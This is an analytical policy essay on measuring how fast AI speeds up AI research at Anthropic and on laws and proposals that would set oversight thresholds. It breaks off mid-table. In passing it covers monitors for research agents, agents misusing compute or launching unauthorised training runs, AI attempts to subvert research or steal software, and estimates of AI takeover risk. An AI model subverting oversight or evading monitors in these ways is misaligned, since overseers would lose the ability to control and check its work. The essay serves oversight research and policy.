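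The criterion relates to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. METR describes the policy's threshold for faster research as an early warning. Crossing it should therefore prompt people to strengthen precautions while there is still time, but does not mean that the models are already dangerous. The phrase in the card gives only a number, without specifying how to measure progress, how long a doubling must last or what the company must then do.

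In July, Anthropic concluded in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) That lower bound is below the threshold, but the estimate has no upper bound.

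METR contributed a short evaluation to the Opus 5.5 card. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not try to check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

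### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI does. Its R&D Automation Index, described in its September post on the pace of AI development, uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that rates work from AL0 to AL5 by how automated it is. At AL4, AI leads a piece of work under human supervision. Anthropic's own models rated records of the company's research on this scale. By their ratings, the share of work that AI led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

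Having a Claude model judge Claude's contribution is an obvious weakness, but the low February figure is somewhat reassuring. If the same model rated both months by the same rules, it could not have been giving AL4 ratings indiscriminately. It might still have rated later work too highly if newer agents wrote longer and more confident accounts of what they had done. People could check for this by rating a random sample from each month without knowing the model's ratings.

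AI's share can also rise without AI taking over work from people. Suppose a company has 100 projects that count equally, and AI leads one of them. If AI agents take on 34 extra projects that nobody would otherwise have done, AI leads 35 of 134, or 26%, and people still lead the same 99.

The index also does not measure pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has compared its experience to Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process makes the next slowest part the bottleneck. If AI did 26% of a fixed programme of research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times, as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still lead.

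Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of growth is little data for a forecast that far ahead, especially if Anthropic gave Claude the easiest work first.

### From eight times the code to research output

Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. He wanted to know how much more research each person would produce as a result. Under his simplest assumptions, research depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

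> research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be half. If the amount of code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, output per researcher grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. It assumes that extra code can make up for other work to a moderate degree. Kwa also tried assumptions under which code is a poorer or a better substitute, and found that the answer hardly changed:

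| How well code substitutes for other work (elasticity) | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (0.5) | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately (1) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Well (2) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers will spend less time on it once AI speeds it up. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding enormously more productive, and they would spend the hours they saved on other research. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more time on it, so a smaller speed-up per hour explains the same volume. The two effects nearly cancel out when output grows about 7.4 times, so the close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the figure used here, eight, happens to be near that point.

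The larger uncertainty is the value of the code. If AI speeds up important code less than routine code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. A METR trial in early 2025 suggested 1.83 times as many, with a plausible range of 1.22 to 2.57. Correcting for this would reduce the factor of eight to about 4.4 and the estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. People also build things with AI that they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for viewing the links between a project's tasks.

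Kwa considers about 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and only Claude had checked the mathematics. A commenter on Kwa's note objects that AI lets people test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. The formula would count all that testing as output.

Even a correct estimate of output per researcher would not show whether Anthropic had passed its threshold, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

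> research speed-up = researcher speed-up^0.55 × growth in computing power^0.45

With computing power held constant, increasing output per researcher to 2.83 times its original level makes research only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would take about 3.5 times the output per researcher. Anthropic could therefore be right that its pace had less than doubled, even if Kwa was right that its researchers had more than doubled their output.

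This method can be far off. The later figure in Anthropic's prospectus is more than 45 times as much code per engineer. Under the simplest assumptions, that implies 6.7 times the output per researcher and research that goes 2.8 times as fast, which is well above the direct estimates of Anthropic's pace.

### What people report about their own speed-up

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is simpler, but people are poor judges of this. In METR's early-2025 trial, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Respondents also tend to report how much faster they finish tasks, including tasks of little value. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold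 gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

A new randomised trial would be the obvious remedy, but METR (2026) reported in February that many more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers would probably have benefited most from AI, so the measured speed-up was likely too low. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

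These problems explain much of METR's criticism in May 2026, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic had argued, relying partly on a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. It criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic's surveys for the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 system cards each had fewer than 20 respondents, so each answer counted for more than five percentage points.

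METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says Anthropic's case also relied on unpublished internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

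### The November assessment

METR then examined Anthropic much more closely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

The team received benchmark scores for unreleased models, headcounts, staff surveys, records of spending on agents, and measures of training compute (the computing power used to train models). It also held about 15 interviews and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

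METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its main conclusion, as reproduced by thezvi, is that Anthropic is probably improving what its models can do "on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR gives this estimate "with high uncertainty" and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It also sees "a significant risk that further capabilities progress could lead to even faster acceleration".

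The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

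The measured speed-up also depends on which models are included. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae. Peter Wildeford, also quoted by thezvi, argues that the acceleration appears only when internal models are included. If he is right, an outside researcher using only public releases could not have found it.

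The various estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

| Evidence | What it measures | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Informal polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Own productivity | About 12× |
| Anthropic's merged code, second quarter of 2026 | Code per person | 8× |
| Kwa's central estimate, July 2026 | Research output per person | About 2.5× |
| METR's survey of technical workers, early 2026 | Value of own work | 1.4–2× |
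| AECI, Anthropic's models | Rate of improvement in benchmark scores | 1.9× |
| The same analysis with all developers' models | Rate of improvement in benchmark scores | 1.4× |

METR treats the staff polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by as much. The Indian Express reports that staff had claimed half as large a gain a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

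METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident of this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times. The estimate could be too high because benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and so may exaggerate real improvement, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But it could be too low as a guide to the future if AI takes over more kinds of research.

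### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

A rate of "around twice" does not show whether the company has met its criterion, because only acceleration caused by AI counts. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If research goes twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. The same calculation gives 1.24 at the low end of METR's range for the overall pace and 2.6 at the high end. The overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one for AI alone to account for a doubling.

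The criterion could also mean that research goes twice as fast as it would without AI. Without AI's contribution to the gain, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one instead of 2 times, so that contribution sped up research by a factor of about 1.67 (2 ÷ 1.2). But researchers already used AI during the baseline period. If it made them 20% faster then, its full effect now would be a factor of 2.0 (1.67 × 1.2). Whether Anthropic has passed the threshold may thus depend on the baseline, which the quoted criterion does not specify.

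METR's Ajeya Cotra, who described the assessment as her colleagues' work, wrote that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, it "looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". The public figures are consistent with her view but do not prove it. They no longer support the description "well short".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on the same day as the assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

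*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

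"Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of an estimate just under 2, but it left out the most useful fact, that the company could not rule out having crossed its own threshold. A rule requiring the estimate and its range, instead of a yes or no, would have made that fact harder to omit.

### Redactions and replies

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of roughly 100 pages, and it redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. There was some disagreement within METR's team,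 according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, replied for the company. In his statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He promised a company report within weeks on its pace and on where it stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

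Brinsa objects that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. thezvi credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants fewer redactions, and suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. He also complains that METR should not have been surprised, since people inside the labs had been warning of fast progress for some time. But those warnings were much harder to evaluate than a figure with a range, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

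McCandlish's concern about a roadmap is a reasonable argument for withholding the evidence from competitors, but not from every outside reviewer. A second team could examine the evidence under the same confidentiality rules and report whether they reach the same estimate. Until one does, readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

### What research pace leaves out

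Research pace affects the demand for oversight, but measuring pace does not measure oversight capacity. Suppose a laboratory's research needs 200 hours of careful review a week and its staff have 250 hours for it, a load ratio of 0.8. If research output doubles, the need rises to 400 hours and the ratio to 1.6. If better tools also halve the time each review takes without lowering its quality, the ratio returns to 0.8. If a second laboratory keeps its research at the old pace but cuts its review hours from 250 to 125, its ratio also rises to 1.6, but the doubling test does not detect this change.

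Weak oversight can even raise the pace that the test measures. If Anthropic eased its code-review bottleneck by leaving some code unreviewed, its models might improve faster for a while, and the measured pace would rise just as it would if AI had made reviewers more efficient. A slow pace is also ambiguous, since it could come from careful checking or a shortage of good ideas.

Counting only AI's contribution creates a different problem, because reviewers have to deal with all the new experiments and models, whether AI or a larger data centre made them possible. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold over two years and output per researcher reached about 3.5 times its old level, AI progress would be 5.1 times as fast by the time AI's own contribution amounted to a doubling. A threshold meant to protect oversight should therefore use the total pace. AI's share is still worth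 reporting because it helps show whether the acceleration is likely to reinforce itself.

Measuring pace also takes time. METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment. In that time, a company working at twice its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in 22 weeks. Even with a year of benchmark scores, the confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Reviewers' working hours and the number of items awaiting review are available every week and would show an overload long before a benchmark trend could confirm that the pace of research had doubled.

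## Laws and proposals that would act on a threshold

Early warning of an overload helps only if someone is then required to act on it. A law could specify who must act and when. The European Union's AI Act partly does this, but it requires human oversight without specifying how to measure it, and its one precise threshold is for something other than oversight. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would restrict AI research, or require safeguards, once AI does enough of the research itself.

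### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act sets out what an overseer of a *high-risk* AI system needs. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, high-risk systems include those used in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Software development and AI research are not among the listed areas, so the article would not normally apply to agents that write code or run experiments inside a laboratory.

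Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, whoever supplies a high-risk system must deliver it in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee it to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
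- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate". They describe what people must be able to do, so in Chan and colleagues' terms they concern oversight capacity rather than oversight achieved. An inspector can easily test a stop button but would find it much harder to judge whether a radiologist who gets 50 AI-flagged scans an hour can still interpret them correctly. The article sets no figure for time, workload or coverage that would settle that question.

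It sets only one number, which applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd with a camera. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate, it does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

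Counting the confirmations is simple, but their value depends on how independent they are. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one false match in 100. If the same confidence score on the screen sways them both, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the rate could stay close to one in ten. The paperwork would look the same in both cases, but an inspector could tell the difference by planting false matches, much as a company could plant faults for its code reviewers.

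*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight, written partly in response to Article 14. It warns that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, and that a poor design can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The framework would measure oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. At a minimum, people should be able to take over when the system fails. A more demanding goal is for them to detect its errors, and a still more demanding one is for people and the AI to achieve better results together than either could alone.

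A regulator could test each of these by timing a handover, planting errors, or comparing the human-AI team's results with those of the AI alone. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can introduce errors and biases themselves. If people's corrections made the results worse, human oversight would fail the last test.

The duties in Article 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national supervision. The postponement could help if the standards supply what the article lacks, such as a minimum review time or a required detection rate for planted errors.

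### The training-compute threshold

The Act does set a precise threshold for *general-purpose* models, which can perform many different tasks. *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses *systemic risk*, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). The model's provider then has extra duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

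The developer can do this measurement itself and do it early. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second will reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act expects providers to know they have exceeded the threshold before the model is complete, because training takes so much planning. A time horizon, by contrast, can be measured only once there is a model to test.

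But training compute is only a proxy for risk. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and those keep changing. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If a leading model had been at the threshold when the Act entered into force in August 2024, leading models two years later would have used about 16 times as much compute at that rate. A fixed threshold would by then have covered many models well behind the leaders.

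A training-compute threshold can also miss capable models. If a better training method halved the computing needed for a given level of ability, a developer could match a model just above the threshold with one well below it. A model's performance also depends on how it is set up after training. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features than with the standard setup, although its training was the same in both cases.

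The Act provides ways to correct such errors. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can designate a model below 10^25 on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider can also contest the presumption with evidence about its model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold therefore works best as an easily applied first filter for deciding which models need a closer look.

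A model's total training compute does not measure oversight. Two laboratories that train identical models fall into the same category, even if one has a load ratio of 0.7 and the other 7. Running thousands of research agents on a finished model does not change that total, though it may overwhelm the people who have to check the agents' work.

Reporting laws could supply some of the missing data. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. If each report said when the incident happened and when the company discovered it, a regulator could calculate time to detection and compare companies. But the 72 hours start only when the company knows about the incident, so a long delay before detection would not break the rule.

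### Six years from proposal to duty

Regulatory lag is the delay between the arrival of a capability and the start of a rule that addresses it. For the AI Act's two-person check, the lag is more than six years and seven months, because face recognition was already in use when the Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 and the check will not apply until 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records a political agreement in December 2023 and the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024.

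The latest postponement alone adds 16 months, in which time horizons would grow sixteenfold if they kept doubling every four months. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. It notes that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a law on AI-written code had been started at the beginning of those four years and had moved as slowly as the two-person check, it would still be more than two and a half years from taking effect.

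Some of this time goes into the consultation and drafting that make a rule workable, and the EU can move faster when it wants to. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties entered into force just over eight months after the Commission proposed it. The Commission can also revise the compute threshold without proposing a new law each time, which reduces the lag. Article 14 contains no number that would need revising as models improve, but this also makes a violation harder for an inspector to prove.

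### Two thresholds for automated research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) directly addresses AI use inside laboratories. It names two thresholds and the safeguards that developers should have in place by the time they reach each one. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts, and its authors come from organisations in several countries, including China and the United States.

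A laboratory reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether the laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train their models, test them and establish that they are safe. A comprehension audit could check this. The laboratory should also have robust tools for detecting agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run.

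No company will test this definition by laying off half its staff, but the definition can be turned into a number. If all staff are equally productive, losing half of them halves their total output, while giving up AI divides that output by the factor by which AI had increased it. The two losses are equal when AI has doubled output per researcher, so any larger increase crosses the threshold.

Kwa's estimates for Anthropic in mid-2026 ranged from slightly below that level to well above it, so the company may have been at or past Threshold One by the summer. A company would also presumably lay off its less productive half, so a smaller gain from AI would be enough to reach the threshold. The conclusion is only as reliable as Kwa's estimates, but it shows that an outsider with the right data could apply the test.

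Threshold Two concerns AI agents that could improve themselves or other systems until they were able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The improvement would have to happen within about a year, with less than 100 times the computing used to train leading models, and with no more help than a handful of people with general technical skills could give. Before agents reach this threshold, developers should be ready to tell their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including from models they use only internally. They should also be able to stop outsiders, employees or the AI systems themselves from stealing their critical software.

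Threshold Two has no metric, although its definition includes figures. Clymer and colleagues explain that developers can notice when improvement levels off but may not be able to tell whether a gradual upward trend will continue. They suggest watching several indicators, such as the pace of algorithmic progress, scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, and controlled trials of how much AI helps staff. The trials may be the hardest to run because developers may refuse to work without AI, as METR found.

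The paper also describes both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". It isn't binding, so nothing has to happen if a company crosses one without the safeguards. Its most useful point for anyone drafting a rule is that most of the safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A law that required companies to begin preparing only on reaching the threshold would therefore come two years too late.

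### Pacing proposals

In 2026 several groups proposed forms of *pacing*, which means deliberately controlling how fast companies develop more capable AI. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, favours an if-then rule. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would face incentives to move resources into spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. Companies below the thresholds could carry on as before.

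The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests actual values. The project, a forecasting group, published its proposals in early August, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing. It offers four options, from the simplest to the most difficult:

| Option | Example | What auditors would check |
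|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving outside customers | Whether any training continues |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research | How much goes to each use |
| Delay before a model may assist AI research | Nine months after its training ends | Training dates, and which models do research |
| Limit on risk | Less than 1% existential risk a month for each company | Risk estimates from several independent assessors |

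The minimum shares would leave 5% of a company's computing power for making its models more capable. If that work had previously used half, its computing power would shrink by 90%, and reviewers would probably have far fewer experiments to check. A company might label its capability research as safety research, so the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that cheated would then reveal its discoveries to competitors. But researchers might keep their best methods out of published safety work, which would make that work less useful. The project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the rules work.

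A nine-month delay would be easier to check, provided auditors could tell which tasks count as AI research. If time horizons double every four months, the models used for research would have horizons about a fifth as long as those of the newest models. Evaluators would have months instead of weeks to test a model before a laboratory relied on it for research, and the public would often have access to it first. Companies now often use models internally before releasing them, as AISI's directors told Burnham.

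The delay could also make automated monitoring more effective. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt monitoring from the rule, so a company could use its newest model to monitor research agents that were at least nine months older. The monitor would then usually be more capable than the agents, the reverse of what Engels and colleagues studied. The company would still have to measure the monitor's miss rate, because its newest model would also be the one evaluators knew least about.

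The AI Futures Project considers a risk limit the best option if assessors can apply it well. Its example assumes that going from AI that can do all coding to AI that surpasses top experts at nearly every mental task would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies work for 18 months, or 54 company-months, and each company-month carries a 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%.

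The project itself calls this limit enormously high. If the rule slowed the transition to 30 months and each company still used its full allowance, the total risk would rise to about 60%, so the monthly limit would have to become stricter as development slowed. Assessors would also have to produce believable estimates of the risk of an event that has never happened, under pressure from the companies they assess.

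None of the four options uses a measure of oversight as its trigger. Pachocki's proposed milestones for understanding and monitoring AI come closer. The AI Futures Project recommends that aggressive pacing begin roughly when a company would rather fire all its software engineers than give up AI. This is a stricter version of Threshold One, and the team's median estimates for when it will arrive range from 2027 to 2030.

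### Legal and political obstacles

The AI Futures Project believes the American government could already require pacing with little preparation. A reader of its post objects that agencies have only the powers statutes give them, and that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. Congress would have to pass a new law, which the reader considers too slow for the timescale. President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails, is also unlikely to ask for such a law. The project replies that agreements between companies or enforcement by individual states might be enough for some of its proposals.

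According to Semafor, the project's related plan for a joint American and Chinese pause also drew criticism from people who want faster AI development and dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity. But a case for pacing does not depend on that idea, because a company whose load ratio is well above 1 has a practical reason to slow down, whatever it thinks about extinction.

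The worry that China would win is a stronger objection. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. If the United States slowed development alone, it could therefore gain a year at most. The project replies that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state, so racing ahead might soon give China the same capabilities.

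### Whether a red line can track the risk

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, yet they were divided over *red lines*, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. One participant, a forecasting researcher, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it should capture. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. A limit could also block useful work if set too early, or be useless if set too late.

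The compute threshold supports the first objection, since a rule about arithmetic operations can cover the wrong models. The usual remedy is to let someone correct the rule, as the Commission can under Article 51. However, the AI Futures Project points out that a fixed limit on computing treats all companies alike, whereas a government could misuse a rule based on judgement to punish a company it dislikes. One of the researchers interviewed, formerly at a leading AI company, made a similar point in calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

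Verification looks less hopeless than it did during the interviews in August and September 2025, because METR has since worked with Anthropic's internal data to estimate the pace of research. Checking training dates or how computing power is divided should be easier than that. But Anthropic invited METR, and an auditor enforcing a legal limit would need access that a company could not withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

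The objection about timing is strongest against permanent bans. It is weaker against an if-then rule, which places little burden on companies until they cross the threshold, or a nine-month delay, which would barely matter if AI contributed little to research. A government could also revise either one as evidence came in.

Five of the participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked. They wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research and to give outsiders a better view of the models they use internally. Such reports would help under almost any later rule, and nobody would have to choose a number now. However, having information does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In June, OpenAI let a flagged test run continue.

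## Choosing and validating a threshold

Anyone who sets a threshold for oversight has to choose a metric, check that it measures what it should, and decide at what value someone must act. Existing proposals are weakest on the last step. Bodkin and colleagues object that it is unclear what value of a metric of automated research would indicate excessive risk. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on their research agents without proposing a level at which they would limit the agents' work.

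The main candidates differ in what they measure, how early they reveal a problem, who has the data, and how a company could game them:

| Metric | What it measures | When it shows a problem | Who has the data | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load ratio | Demand relative to capacity | Early | Company | Assume shorter reviews |
| Fan-out | Capacity | Early | Company | Count only interruptions as supervision |
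| Review coverage | Achieved oversight | Early | Company; anyone, for open-source projects | Approve work without reading it |
| Time to audit | Achieved oversight | Fairly early | Company | Leave out work that nobody reviewed |
| Monitor's miss rate | Capacity | Early | Company or outside testers | Test with easy attacks |
| Evaluation lag | Achieved oversight of a model | Early | Company and evaluator | Call useful work "internal testing" |
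| Comprehension audits | Understanding, one part of achieved oversight | Fairly early | Auditors | Cram before the meeting |
| Pace of research | Demand | After months of measurement | Company | Pick a favourable baseline |
| Training compute | Demand, very roughly | Early | Company | Run more agents on a finished model |
| Time to detection | Achieved oversight | Late | Company, sometimes the victim | Avoid searching old records |
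| Escaped defects | Gap | Late | Company, later its customers | Label serious defects as minor |

The early metrics mostly measure demand, capacity or whether a check took place. A laboratory could do well on all of them and still release faulty work because its reviewers missed the faults. A count of escaped defects would reveal this, but only after the faults could have done damage. In nearly every row, the company holds the data, so a regulator would need either access or a trusted auditor.

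### GovAI's fourteen metrics

The fullest list of candidates is in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the GovAI paper that defines demand, capacity and achieved oversight. It rates how feasible each metric would be to collect:

| Metric | Part of oversight it tracks | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | None | High |
| 2. Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Demand | Moderate |
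| 3. Staged attempts by AI to subvert research | Capacity | Low to moderate |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Demand | High |
| 5. Fall in the computing power needed for a given result | None | Moderate to high |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Capacity | High |
| 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Achieved oversight, demand | Low to moderate |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Achieved oversight | Moderate |
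| 9. Oversight retrospectives | Achieved oversight, demand, gap | Low to moderate |
| 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Demand | Low to moderate |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Capacity, achieved oversight | Moderate to high |
| 12. How the company divides its computing power | None | Moderate to high |
| 13. Computing's share of research spending | None | High |
| 14. Lists of what AI systems may do without approval | Demand | Moderate to high |

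Ten of the fourteen metrics bear on oversight. The other four show how much of the research AI does or how fast AI is improving. The thresholds that Chan and colleagues quote from company safety frameworks also concern these things. For example, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, whether or not anyone can check its work.

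Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that want to track oversight start with the decision survey, time tracking and permission lists. A permission list is easy to collect and changes as soon as a company lets its agents launch training runs unsupervised, although staff may grant exceptions or approve requests without looking. Time-tracking software could classify what researchers do on their screens, which would show how many hours they spend reviewing AI output. A company could then compare those hours with the hours it assumed when calculating its load ratio.

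### The oversight retrospective

The oversight retrospective measures the oversight gap most directly, but it also takes the most effort. The company takes a random sample of AI-generated outputs, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs from monitoring training runs. It records how people and AI reviewed each output, how severe each defect was, and whether someone found the defect during review, before the output went into use, or afterwards.

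Here is what part of the result might look like at an imaginary company:

| Level of review | Outputs | Serious defects found after release | Serious defects per 1,000 outputs | Median time to discovery |
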